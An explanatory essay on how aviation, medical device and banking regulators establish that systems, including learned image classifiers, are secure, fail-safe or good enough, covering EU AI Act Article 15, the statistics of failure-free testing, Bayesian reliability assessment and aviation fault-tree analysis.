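# Showing that a system is secure, fail-safe or good enough: aviation, medical devices, finance and machine learning

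## What does it mean to show that a system is secure, fail-safe or good enough?

Assurance is confidence, justified by evidence, that a system has a stated property. Aircraft manufacturers, medical device makers and banks all have to provide it to people outside the team that built the system, usually a public regulator, and each industry has its own long-standing practice for doing so. A system is secure if it resists attack, fail-safe if its foreseeable failures do not lead to unacceptable harm, and good enough if it reaches a performance floor, meaning a minimum level of measured performance in a stated use.

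Most of this practice was developed for mechanical parts and for software that people wrote from requirements. All three industries now also use learned models, which are functions whose parameters a computer has fitted to data. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) lists aviation applications that companies are already exploring, including assistance to pilots and air traffic controllers, drone operations and predictive maintenance.

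A hypothetical company designs an image classifier, a learned model that sorts pictures into categories, and trains three versions of it. The first examines camera pictures of the runway ahead of an aircraft and warns the pilot of any vehicle there. The second sorts a clinic's photographs of the retina into those with signs of disease and those without. The third compares a bank customer's live picture with the photograph in a passport and reports whether they match. The engineering is much the same for all three, but a regulator will want a different demonstration for each.

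### Three claims and their logical form

A performance floor is a claim about an average. Let f be the classifier, x an image, y the correct answer for that image, and D the population of cases in which the classifier will work. The claim is:

P(f(x) = y) ≥ p, for cases (x, y) drawn from D

Here p is the floor, say 0.97. Whether a classifier meets it depends heavily on D. Suppose 95% of a bank's customers resemble the people in the training pictures, and the classifier is right for 99% of them but for only 60% of everyone else. Its average accuracy is 0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.60, or about 0.97, so the bank meets its floor even though the classifier is wrong for 40% of the smaller group. The bank could set a separate floor for each group or type of error, but each floor would still apply to an average. A single mistake does not refute a claim about an average. A large enough sample from D can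 support one, but claiming a smaller error rate requires more test cases.

Fail-safety has a different shape. Engineers draw up a list M of foreseeable failures (the camera freezes, the power drops, the classifier misses a vehicle) and claim:

for every failure m in M, the harm that follows from m is acceptable

Whether a system is fail-safe depends on what the rest of the system and the people around it do after the classifier fails, and hardly at all on how often the classifier is right. One listed failure with a bad outcome refutes the claim that the system is fail-safe. In practice, engineers relax this standard by weighing severity against likelihood, so they can tolerate a grave outcome if they show that it is improbable enough. An unlisted failure is worse in a way, because the claim does not cover it and the omission may go unnoticed.

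A security claim also begins with "every", but it ranges over the choices of an opponent:

for every action a open to an attacker within threat model T, a does not cause the stated harm

A threat model T is a defender's set of assumptions about what an attacker knows, wants and can do. The attacker's possible actions can't all be listed, so the defender specifies their limits instead. For example, T might cover anyone who can stand in front of the camera but cannot reach the software. Without T, the claim that a system is secure is meaningless, because an attacker with free access to the machine can replace the classifier.

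A classifier's average performance can be very different from its performance on inputs an opponent chooses. For example, a visual pattern that makes the classifier overlook a truck might turn up in ordinary flying once in a billion pictures. It would have no visible effect on the average, and random testing would almost certainly miss it. But an attacker who discovers the pattern can print it on a tarpaulin and use it every time.

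### Each claim can hold while the others fail

In trials at many airports, the cockpit classifier detects 99 of every 100 vehicles, which meets the required minimum, so the performance claim is true. The fail-safe claim is false, because when the camera freezes, the classifier keeps classifying the last clear picture, and the pilot hears nothing and assumes the runway is empty. The security claim is also false, because the tarpaulin hides a truck from the classifier.

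The bank's engineers designed its identity check so that every fault they could think of, from a blurred picture to a lost connection, sends the customer to a clerk. They also put a low spending limit on new accounts to reduce the loss from an accidental false match. The bank can accept a delay at the counter or a small loss, so the check is fail-safe. It still performs badly if it sends half of all honest customers to the counter. It is also insecure if a fraudster can produce fake video that matches reliably, because he can then open a thousand accounts in a week. The spending limit was adequate for occasional accidental matches, but it was not designed for someone who causes them repeatedly on purpose.

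The clinic's version runs on a locked workstation with no network connection, and against an outsider who cannot enter the building it is secure. It may still miss a third of the diseased eyes, and it may report "no disease found" when an image file arrives half empty. (An extreme case makes the same point: an identity check that rejects everybody is proof against impersonation, and useless.)

The properties can also conflict. It is sound fail-safe design for the cockpit system to report a fault and switch itself off when its camera is dazzled, but this lets anyone with a bright enough laser switch it off.

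### The working vocabulary

A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm. One hazard for the cockpit system is an occupied runway with no warning to the pilot. Another is a false warning just before touchdown, which could provoke a needless and risky manoeuvre. A safe state is a condition that a system can enter after a failure and that keeps the harm acceptable. In the clinic, "no result, refer to a doctor" is a safe state as long as a doctor is available. In the cockpit, showing "warning unavailable" on a lamp can also be a safe state, because pilots routinely land without such a system. Being switched off is not a safe state for a system that the aircraft needs to stay in the air.

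Verification means checking that a system meets its specified requirements. Validation means checking that the system, or the requirements themselves, suit the intended use. Suppose the requirement is to detect a vehicle on the runway at 1,500 metres in daylight. Testing whether the classifier does this is verification, and checking whether 1,500 metres leaves the pilot time to abandon the landing is validation. A system can pass every verification test even if the requirement is wrong. "Validation" also has two other uses that cause confusion. Banks use it for the whole review of a model, while machine-learning engineers call the data used to tune a model during development a "validation set".

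An assurance case is a written argument that a system has a stated property in a stated use. It explains why evidence such as test results and design documents supports that claim. Engineers call it a safety case when the property is safety. The clinic's case might open with the claim that the classifier is safe for screening adults at named sites. It would then divide that into narrower claims about missed disease, unreadable images and tampering, attach evidence to each, and record assumptions such as the model of camera. A sceptical reader can then point to the step that they find unconvincing. A persuasive case may still be mistaken, and a system may be safe even if nobody has shown that it is.

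### How engineers train and test a learned model, and why its failures are hard to list

To build the clinic's classifier, engineers collect perhaps 100,000 photographs of retinas, have specialists label each one, and divide the collection into training, validation and test sets. A program runs the training photographs through a function with millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. It scores how far each output is from the label, changes the parameters slightly to lower the score, and repeats the process many times. The aim is to find parameters θ that make (1/n) Σ L(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ) small, where xᵢ is a photograph, yᵢ is its label, L is the error score on one photograph and n is the number of photographs. The engineers use the validation set to choose between versions and to set the threshold at which an output counts as "diseased". They then run the chosen version on the test set,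 which they didn't use for those choices. The share of correct answers estimates how well the classifier will do on new photographs of the same sort. Engineers often then freeze the parameters, so that the model in service is the one they tested.

This procedure reduces an average, and performance claims are claims about averages. The basic version does nothing to promote fail-safety or security. The test-set estimate also applies only to cases that resemble the test set, and cases from a new camera or a different patient group may not.

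Engineers know a good deal about how worn parts fail. They can measure how fast a brake disc thins, and they have decades of maintenance records showing how discs fail. A coding error departs from something written down, so a reviewer can trace a requirement to the lines that implement it and find the one that is wrong. The classifier has no line of code for "vehicle", because its behaviour comes from all the parameters acting together. Its errors may cluster in conditions that nobody thought to name, such as a wet runway at dawn, or may arise because it relies on an incidental mark that one clinic's camera leaves on every picture. EASA likewise notes that it is hard to describe such behaviour fully by passing requirements down from system to component, and that the behaviour is inseparable from the data and the learning process. Retraining to fix one error can also introduce another elsewhere.

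Some causes of an image classifier's failures are well known, such as blur, glare and rare categories. Large conventional programs also contain errors that no reviewer has found, and engineers can test a classifier on a million pictures far more cheaply than they can wear out a million brake discs. Designers of a fail-safe system also do not need to list every cause of a wrong output. They can treat "missed vehicle" and "false alarm" as the failures, whatever their cause, and examine what happens after each. But a fallback protects only if something triggers it, and a confident wrong answer may look just like a confident right one. Security suffers most from the gap in knowledge, because an attacker can search for failures that the developer did not find.

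### Who decides, and when

The three industries place the decision at different points in a system's life.

| Industry | Who decides | When | Question that usually comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | The aviation authority, such as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the US or EASA in the EU | Before the design enters service | Is it fail-safe? |
| Medical devices | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in the US; in the EU a notified body, an assessor that a national authority has designated | Before sale, for most devices above the lowest risk class | Is it good enough? |
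| Banks | The bank's own reviewers, then its supervisors | Internal review before use; supervision mostly during use | Is it good enough (credit and risk models)? Is it secure (identity checks and payments)? |

Aviation regulators consider failure first because one accident can kill several hundred people, and an aircraft in flight cannot stop when something breaks. An approval that came after the first accident would be of little use. With a medical test, by contrast, doctors already expect some mistakes, the mistakes harm patients one at a time, and the benefit is the reason to accept any risk. The regulator therefore needs to know early how often the test is right in the patients the maker intends it for.

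Banks are harder to classify. A poor credit model does its damage gradually, through defaults that can later be compared with the forecast, and banks hold capital against losses. Supervisors can therefore rely heavily on what they find while a model is in use, and their guidance on models is mostly about measured performance and review. The main exception is the internal models that set a bank's own capital requirement, which the bank generally needs permission to use beforehand. For identity checks, security has to come first, because people can make money each time they get past one.

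These differences are in the order and weight of the questions, and every regulator asks more than one. EASA's suggested questions for aviation authorities cover whether a model performs at an appropriate level, whether the evidence extends to abnormal and edge-case conditions, and how the operator will detect cyber threats after deployment. EASA also ties the amount of evidence to how much people rely on a tool. A tool may need no qualification if somebody else fully and independently checks its output, but if people rely on it without such a check, its level of qualification should match the risk. By that reasoning, the same classifier needs much less evidence when a specialist rereads every photograph than when the clinic sends patients home based on its output alone.

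### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) addresses all three questions by setting accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity requirements for AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk.

The European Commission's *Article 15* requires providers to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and to declare that level, and the metrics behind it, in the instructions for use. This is a minimum performance requirement without a number. A system must also be robust, meaning "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in itself or its surroundings. Providers may achieve this through technical redundancy, which may include backup or fail-safe plans. A safe state is therefore allowed but not required, and a second camera that kept the runway warning going would also count. For systems that continue to learn in service, providers must also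 control feedback loops in which biased outputs become later inputs.

The cybersecurity paragraph requires resilience against unauthorised third parties who exploit vulnerabilities to alter a system's use, outputs or performance. It lists the attacks specific to learned models: tampering with training data or pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause a mistake, and attacks on confidentiality. This is about half of a threat model, because it covers the attacker's aims and some routes of attack but not the attacker's resources. Read literally, it also leaves out employees who abuse legitimate access.

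Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identified legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions, which they said had received little attention. The Act's terms "appropriate" and "as possible" set no threshold for compliance, so technical standards and benchmarks have to define what they require in practice. The standards are late, and the recitals to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the regulation that amended the Act in July 2026, give this delay as one reason for the changes.

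Article 15 applies to the three industries by different routes, the most direct being for credit scoring. Annex III of the Act lists assessing the creditworthiness of individuals as a high-risk use, so Article 15 binds the provider of the credit model, whether that is a software company or the bank itself. Annex III also covers remote biometric identification, but it excludes systems that only confirm that a person is who they claim to be. Article 15 therefore does not apply to the bank's face check, even though that is the system fraudsters try to fool in person.

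The AI Act covers medical devices through Annex I, which lists existing product laws. Device law is in Section A of that annex, and an AI device is high-risk if device law already requires an outside assessor to examine it. The amended Article 43 requires the maker of such a device to satisfy both the AI Act and device law in a single assessment (official text reproduced in Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where the AI Act's requirements can be relaxed because device law protects people equally well.

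This arrangement may not last. *AI in Medicine*, from Harvard Law School's Petrie-Flom Center, reports that the Commission proposed in December 2025 to move device law to Section B. This would exempt AI devices from the Act's high-risk requirements, though the Commission could still adopt specific rules later. The industry association MedTech Europe reported in its *AI Digital Health Newsletter* that the Omnibus kept parallel requirements, and that it now looks to the revision of device law to change them. The European Parliament's public health committee has backed removing duplicate requirements, according to *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale* on the Romanian news site caleaeuropeana.ro, but the committee's position does not change the law.

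Aviation is already in Section B, and Article 15 does not bind an aircraft manufacturer directly. Article 108 of the Act amended the EU's basic aviation regulation to make the Commission take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation rules for AI safety components. The Omnibus added the same duty to seven more articles of that regulation. The runway warning would count as a safety component because it is intended to prevent or reduce a risk to people. The phrase "take into account" leaves room to adapt the requirements, and EASA has proposed its own detailed specifications in response.

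The start dates differ by route. The Future of Life Institute's text of the Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, moves the date for Annex III uses, including credit scoring, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For Annex I products, which here means medical devices in practice, the date moves from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Article 15 itself has no start date for aircraft makers, but the duty on aviation rule-makers already applies.

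A provider that has lawfully placed one unit of a given type and model on the market before the relevant date may keep selling identical units without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. A frozen classifier could therefore remain exempt from Article 15 for years. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception, and their providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030.

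## How much can testing alone show?

A little testing can establish a modest level of performance, but the amount needed grows in proportion to the rarity of the failures it has to rule out. A bank with a set of labelled pictures can check in an afternoon that its classifier is right 97% of the time. Checking that an aircraft system fails less than once in a billion hours would require running it for longer than any manufacturer can.

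### The bound from a test without failures

Suppose a system fails with an unknown probability p on each trial, where a trial might be one picture, one hour of flight or one mile of driving. If the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one does not change the odds for the next, the chance of seeing no failure in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance shrinks as p grows, and it reaches 5% when:

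(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3, which for small p gives p ≈ 3/n

After n trials without a failure, a tester can claim with 95% confidence that the system's failure probability per trial is below 3/n. A system with a higher failure probability would fail at least once in more than 95% of such n-trial tests. The probability that the system is good enough also depends on what the tester had reason to believe beforehand, so it may not be 95%. For 99% confidence, the bound is 4.6/n. If the system fails once in the n trials, the 95% bound is about 4.7/n.

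Few tests are needed to support a performance floor, and 100 correct answers in a row are enough for a floor of 97%. But supporting a target of one failure in 10⁹ hours, the order of magnitude that aviation requires for catastrophic failures, takes about 3 × 10⁹ failure-free hours. That is about 340,000 years for one unit running day and night, or 340 years for a thousand units.

Image classifiers look easier to test, because a computer can get through 10,000 labelled pictures in minutes. If the classifier makes no errors on them, its error rate is below 3 in 10,000 with 95% confidence. But the runway classifier might make one decision a second, or 3,600 an hour, and an error rate of 3 in 10,000 would still allow about one error an hour. To bring the bound down to one error in 10⁹ hours, engineers would need about 10¹³ independent pictures with correct labels and no errors on any of them.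 (A warning system can combine several pictures so that one error does no harm, but then the test has to cover the combined system.)

The test is also hard to pass. A system that is twice as good as its target has only a 22% chance of completing the required trials without a failure. It has to be nearly 60 times as good as the target to have a 95% chance.

### The 1993 arguments about ultra-high reliability

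*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) examined whether this arithmetic applies to software. The formula above does apply, because inputs arrive unpredictably and failures therefore look random to an observer, even though software does not wear out and always gives the same answer for a given input in a given state. For a permitted failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour mission, Butler and Finelli calculated that a tester running one copy would wait on average 10¹⁰ hours, or more than a million years, for the first failure. With 10,000 copies, the wait would still be 114 years.

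Engineers normally repair each fault as they find it, and a reliability growth model estimates the reliability of the latest version by extrapolating from the improvement after earlier repairs. Butler and Finelli fitted such a model to data from an earlier experiment on six programs. For one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. The model implied that this program would need 23 repairs to reach the target. Across the six programs, just finding the last fault would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

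Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, explained why reliability improves more slowly as testing and repair continue. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to be found first, so each later fault takes longer to find and removing it improves the program less. In test data from a command and control system, after 40 failures the total time on test was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure. After 130 failures, it was 70 times the estimate. A repair can also introduce a new fault, a possibility that most reliability growth models leave out.

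Redundancy works well for hardware, but it may not overcome the limits of testing software, because separately written programs can fail together. Suppose three teams write separate versions of a program, the versions vote on every output, and each version fails once in a million executions. If the versions run once a second and fail independently, Butler and Finelli calculated that the chance of two failing together in a given hour is about one in 100 million. If they don't fail independently, that chance could be anywhere from zero to about one in 100. Butler and Finelli cited an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more coincident errors than independence would predict. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are hard for everybody. Two classifiers trained on the same photographs should also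 tend to fail together, since a condition missing from the photographs is missing from the training of both.

Littlewood and Strigini also considered how confident an observer should be after failure-free testing. If the observer starts with no opinion about a program and watches it run for t₀ hours without failure, the probability that it runs for another t hours without failure is t₀/(t₀ + t). The program therefore has an even chance of running for another t₀ hours, so a median life of 10⁹ hours requires 10⁹ hours of testing. Other kinds of evidence also add limited confidence. If a development method has met its target on all of n earlier products, and the observer had no prior opinion of it, the expected chance that the next product meets the target is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the next product still has a 1 in 12 chance of missing the target. A mathematical proof can contain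 mistakes, and it applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that combining these kinds of evidence raises confidence, but often leaves it several orders of magnitude short of the level required.

People have since drawn opposite conclusions from this work. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini described one group of experts who reject failure probabilities for design faults altogether, and another who cite the impossibility argument to defend certification based on good development practice. Littlewood and Strigini disagreed with both groups. They thought a calculation that shows limited grounds for confidence is useful because the public can then decide what risk to accept. They also denied having set a fixed numerical limit, since what testers can show depends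 on the system and the evidence they can collect.

According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, highly recommends probabilistic testing at its strictest level but acknowledges that ultra-high reliability is hard to demonstrate. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argued that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case.

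### What prior evidence can add

The 3/n bound leaves out everything that engineers knew before the test. In Bayesian inference, an assessor includes that knowledge by expressing existing beliefs about the failure probability as a "prior" distribution, then updating it with the test results. When failures are rare, the answer depends heavily on the prior, and few assessors can justify a complete one. An arbitrary prior chosen for convenience may give a dangerously optimistic answer.

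Conservative Bayesian inference asks for less. The assessor states only what the evidence supports, and the method finds the prior that fits those statements and gives the least favourable answer. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied it to self-driving cars. Let θ be the assessor's prior confidence that the failure rate is no worse than an engineering goal ε, and let b be the less strict bound that the test has to support. In the worst case, a car that meets the goal only just meets it, and a car that misses the goal has a failure rate just above b, where it is hardest to tell from an acceptable one. After n miles without a failure, the assessor's confidence that the rate is within b is at least:

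θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ]

Zhao and colleagues set b to 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the rate for human drivers in the US in 2013, and ε to a hundredth of that.

| Starting point | Miles without a death needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 3/n bound | 275 million |
| Conservative Bayesian, 90% prior confidence in the goal | 69 million |
| Conservative Bayesian, 10% prior confidence in the goal | 476 million |

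For an assessor who starts undecided, with a prior confidence of 50%, the same formula gives about 273 million miles, which is close to the figure from the 3/n bound. An assessor who starts at 90% needs only a quarter as many miles, but already has most of the final confidence before testing starts.

The result depends on how well θ can be justified. Zhao and colleagues suggested basing it on how similar systems have performed and on simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify by conventional means, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop. Littlewood and Strigini found this kind of evidence thin in 1993, and it is thinner still for a new learned model with no such subsystem to back it up. An assessor with these beliefs also cannot support a claim stricter than the goal ε, however far the car drives without a death. Failures add many miles to the driving required. After one death,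 an assessor with 90% prior confidence needs about 3.9 billion miles to support a bound of 4.12 deaths per billion miles, compared with only 1.15 billion under an ordinary Bayesian calculation that treats all failure rates as equally likely beforehand.

Salako and Muhammad (2025) point out in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* that whether a prior is conservative depends on the claim, the assessor's beliefs and the statistical model. The worst-case prior for one claim may be optimistic for another, so an assessor cannot work out one prior and reuse it for other claims.

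*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) shows that prior belief about aircraft software can also be expressed as a probability that the program contains no faults. If that probability is 0.99, the program has at least a 99% chance of never failing, however long it runs. This avoids the problem of endless testing, but developers of a classifier cannot use it, because they already know that the classifier makes errors.

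### The assumptions, and how learned models break them

All these calculations assume that the trials are independent and resemble real use, that somebody judges every output correctly, and that the system does not change after the test.

A failure rate describes a system in a particular environment. Littlewood and Strigini noted that the same operating system is much more reliable at some sites than at others, and that nobody knew how to convert a figure from one environment to another. This matters more for a learned model, whose errors may be concentrated in a few conditions. Suppose 1% of the 10,000 runway pictures show a wet runway at dawn. The classifier gets all of them right, but 100 pictures can only show that the error rate in that condition is below 3%. At an airport where a fifth of landings happen on wet runways at dawn, those landings alone could raise the overall error rate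 to 0.6%, which is 20 times the bound the test seemed to give. If the test contained no such pictures, it gives no bound for that condition.

Test results are not independent when errors cluster. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) describes several ways this can happen. A system may enter a region of difficult inputs and stay there, its surroundings may become steadily more stressful, or a first failure may corrupt its internal state. A camera classifier almost inevitably has the first problem, because consecutive frames look much alike. If the 10,000 pictures come from 50 landings, and the classifier tends to get either all or none of the pictures from a landing right, the test amounts to 50 trials. The bound is then about 6% of landings, which is too high to support a safety claim.

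Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied a classifier that decides whether a car's safety monitor should intervene. They found that if an assessor has some doubt that the classifier's failures are independent, worst-case confidence first rises as classifications without a failure accumulate, then falls towards zero. This happens because an unreliable system can also produce a long clean run if the whole test took place in easy conditions. The longer the run, the more strongly it favours that explanation over an acceptable system that occasionally fails independently. Salako and Zhao also found that testing is futile unless the assessor starts with enough confidence, and that in some scenarios a clean record supports less confidence than one with a few failures. These are worst-case calculations,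 and Salako and Muhammad's results stay close to the independent case for longer when the doubt is small.

The test pictures must also be independent of the choice of model. Engineers who test many versions on the same pictures and keep the best one are partly selecting for luck. A version whose error rate is exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of a clean test. If the engineers try 60 such versions and their errors are unrelated, the chance that at least one passes is 95%. Versions of one model usually share errors, which reduces the effect but does not remove it. A simple correction is to count every attempt and raise the bound to allow for them, which for 60 attempts means going from 3/n to about 7/n. This does not work if engineers look at the individual errors and retrain the model to remove them, or if test pictures are in the training data. The score then shows how well the model handles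 those pictures, but may not show how well it handles new ones.

Judging outputs is simple when a written requirement defines the right answer, but for the retina classifier the right answer is a specialist's label. If specialists mislabel one photograph in 100, the clinic cannot use agreement with them to show an error rate much below 1%, however many photographs it adds. In driving, the record may not contain the right answer. As Salako and Muhammad explained, if a monitor brakes and no accident follows, that does not show that braking was necessary. Analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened without braking, and they need a separate model to do so.

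The record also has to show what kind of error occurred. Salako and Muhammad compared assessors who know only that a classifier has failed with assessors who know whether it missed a hazard or raised a false alarm. In one example, the classifier failed once after about 9 × 10¹¹ correct classifications. An assessor who distinguished the two types of error would need about 10¹³ further correct classifications to restore confidence, roughly a thousand times as many as one who did not. With weaker prior evidence, no number would be enough. Ignoring the type of error can therefore make an assessment too optimistic, even when the assessor means to be cautious.

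Finally, a test result applies to the version that engineers tested. Retraining can change every parameter of a learned model, so the old version's record counts as evidence for the new version only to the extent that someone can argue the new one is no worse. Zhao and colleagues calculated how much more testing a new version needs if the old one has driven the 69 million miles required in their earlier example. If the assessor is certain that the new version is at least as safe, it needs no further testing. With 99% confidence, it needs about 19 million more miles without a death. With 80% confidence, it needs about 170 million, which is more than the old version needed. They applied the same numbers to a car that moves to a new city.

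More testing before a change does not fully make up for limited testing after it. In a numerical example in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), a vehicle had completed 200 scenarios without failure in its new setting. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old setting raised the assessor's confidence only from 0.844 to about 0.899, and the gains were levelling off.

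### Simulation and accelerated testing

Computers can run some tests much faster than real time. By 2020, according to Zhao and colleagues, the self-driving car company Waymo had driven more than 20 million autonomous miles on public roads and simulated more than 10 billion. The road miles are less than a tenth of the 275 million that the 3/n bound requires to show parity with human drivers, but the simulated miles are more than 36 times that number.

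Simulated testing saves the most time for systems that act rarely. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a test takes a tenth of a second, a system that receives one input a month could be tested to their target for a ten-hour mission in 16 days. A flight control system that receives ten inputs a second would need more than a million years. Littlewood and Strigini reported in 2011 that the proposed protection system for a British nuclear reactor was required to fail on no more than one demand in 10⁹. Showing this takes 3 × 10⁹ simulated demands without a failure. At a tenth of a second per demand, a thousand computers could finish in three and a half days. Faster computing since 1993 means that testing can now show much higher reliability for such systems.

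Engineers can save more time by simulating rare and dangerous situations more often than they occur, a technique called importance sampling. They draw each situation x from an artificial distribution q in place of the natural distribution D, and correct for this by weighting every failure:

estimated failure probability = (1/n) Σ F(xᵢ) × D(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

Here F(xᵢ) is 1 if the system fails in situation xᵢ and 0 otherwise. Cross-entropy methods adjust q in stages so that more samples fall where failures are likely.

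Suppose low sun blinds the runway camera in one landing in 100,000. If engineers simulate 3,000 of these landings without a missed vehicle, they can put the probability of a miss in glare below one in 1,000. Multiplying this by the frequency of glare shows that glare causes missed vehicles in fewer than one in 10⁸ landings. Engineers would need 300 million runs to reach the same bound if they simulated landings in their natural proportions. The bound holds only if the estimated frequency of glare is right, and it doesn't cover failures in other conditions, including those that nobody thought to simulate.

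Simulated evidence also depends on a simulator that reproduces the relevant failures. Salako and Muhammad noted that accelerated methods typically need validated models or detailed data, and Littlewood and Strigini observed in 2011 that once testing becomes cheap, the main doubts concern the test equipment and the procedure for judging the answers. These doubts are substantial for a camera classifier, because engineers can compare simulated pictures with thousands of recordings of ordinary landings but may have only a handful of recordings of the glare they built the simulator to study. The classifier may also respond to small details of a rendered picture that a person would not notice. If a reviewer thinks there is a 1% chance that the simulator leaves out the failures that matter, a billion simulated runs without a failure will not reduce that chance.

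## How does aviation show that a failure will not be catastrophic?

Manufacturers base their safety case on the design of an aircraft system, because testing it directly would take billions of hours. They assume that parts will fail, work out what each failure would do to the aircraft, and show that a disaster would take several independent failures on the same flight. They can measure how often parts fail and calculate how often the failures would coincide. Software has no comparable failure rate, so manufacturers offer evidence of how carefully people specified, wrote and checked it.

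The rule for large aeroplanes is section 25.1309 of the US airworthiness standards (14 CFR part 25), and EASA's counterpart is CS-25.1309. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) rewrote the US section, effective 26 September 2024, and brought it closer to the European one. The FAA's accompanying guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), describes one acceptable way to comply, but a manufacturer may propose another.

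### Severity, probability and the ban on single failures

The rule applies to "failure conditions", which are states of the aircraft such as "the pilots cannot control pitch". One failure condition can have many causes. The worse its effect, the less often the rule allows it to occur.

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour | Development assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|
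| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit | E |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the pilots | 10⁻³ (no calculation needed) | D |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | 10⁻⁵ | C |
| Hazardous | Pilots too burdened to be relied on, or a few serious or fatal injuries | 10⁻⁷ | B |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ | A |

The development assurance level grades how rigorously engineers must develop the function. Under the regulation, a catastrophic condition must be "extremely improbable", meaning that nobody expects it in the whole operating life of all aircraft of the type. The numerical limits come from the guidance rather than the regulation, and are approximate. The FAA may accept a calculated value up to three times the limit for a catastrophic condition, because data on part failures are rarely precise.

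The figure of 10⁻⁹ dates from British work on Concorde in the 1960s. Severe accidents then happened about once per million flight hours, and the British authority attributed roughly a tenth of them to aircraft systems. It set a total limit of 10⁻⁷ per flight hour for system failures and later divided that among an assumed 100 catastrophic failure conditions, which gave 10⁻⁹ for each.

Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, derived the limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour another way. If 100 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, they accumulate about 10⁷ hours, so a failure condition with a probability of 10⁻⁹ per hour has a 1% chance of ever occurring in the fleet. He also noted that manufacturers now build some types in the thousands. If 5,000 aircraft each flew that many hours, 100 conditions that only just met the limit would cause about 50 catastrophes.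 The FAA does not treat the numbers as accident targets. It keeps them because aircraft designed this way have proved acceptably safe in service. Part of that safety must come from design practice that goes beyond the numerical limit.

Under one such practice, now part of the rule, no single failure may cause a catastrophic condition, however improbable that failure is. The earlier US wording, reproduced in LegalFix's *§ 25.1309*, limited only the probability of such conditions, although the FAA's guidance was already based on fail-safe design. Engineers must assume that any one part will fail on any flight. They may disregard a failure only if every knowledgeable person would agree that it would not happen, and they may not use a probability calculation to reach that judgement. Separate rules cover a few failures that no backup can contain, such as an engine rotor bursting through its casing.

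### From hazard assessment to fault tree

In a hypothetical airliner, computers move the elevator, the tail surface that pitches the nose up or down. The safety work begins with a functional hazard assessment, in which engineers and pilots list what the elevator function does and ask what would happen if it stopped, worked wrongly or acted without a command. They do this before they know how the system will work inside, and they classify each failure condition by its effects on the aircraft, the crew and everyone else. Losing elevator control would be catastrophic, while losing the display of the elevator's position might be minor.

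This classification is a judgement, and much of the later work depends on it. For a major condition, a manufacturer can often rely on a qualitative assessment or the service history of a similar system. Hazardous and catastrophic conditions normally require a detailed analysis, usually with numbers. An error that puts a condition one class too low therefore reduces the scrutiny that might have exposed the error.

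For a catastrophic condition, analysts usually draw a fault tree. They put the condition at the top and work down through the events that could cause it. An OR gate joins events that are each sufficient, and an AND gate joins events that must happen together. Suppose two computer channels can each move the elevator alone, each channel fails once in 100,000 hours, and an average flight lasts two hours. Both channels work at take-off. Losing control requires channel A AND channel B to fail:

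chance that one channel fails during a flight: 10⁻⁵ × 2 = 2 × 10⁻⁵

chance that both fail, if independent: (2 × 10⁻⁵)² = 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per flight, or 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ per flight hour

The design's failure rate is one-fifth of the limit, and the engineers needed only a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour for each channel, which they can measure.

Now suppose that one channel failure in 100 has a cause that disables both channels, such as overheating in the bay where both computers sit. The tree gains an OR branch for the shared cause:

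10⁻⁵ × 0.01 + 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ ≈ 10⁻⁷ per flight hour

The condition is now 100 times more likely than the limit allows, and adding a third computer in the same bay would make almost no difference. To meet the limit, no more than about one channel failure in 10,000 could have a shared cause. Engineers would need to see tens of thousands of channel failures to establish that from experience, and at 10⁻⁵ per hour this would take billions of hours. The testing problem from the previous section therefore remains, but it now applies to the assumption that the failures are independent.

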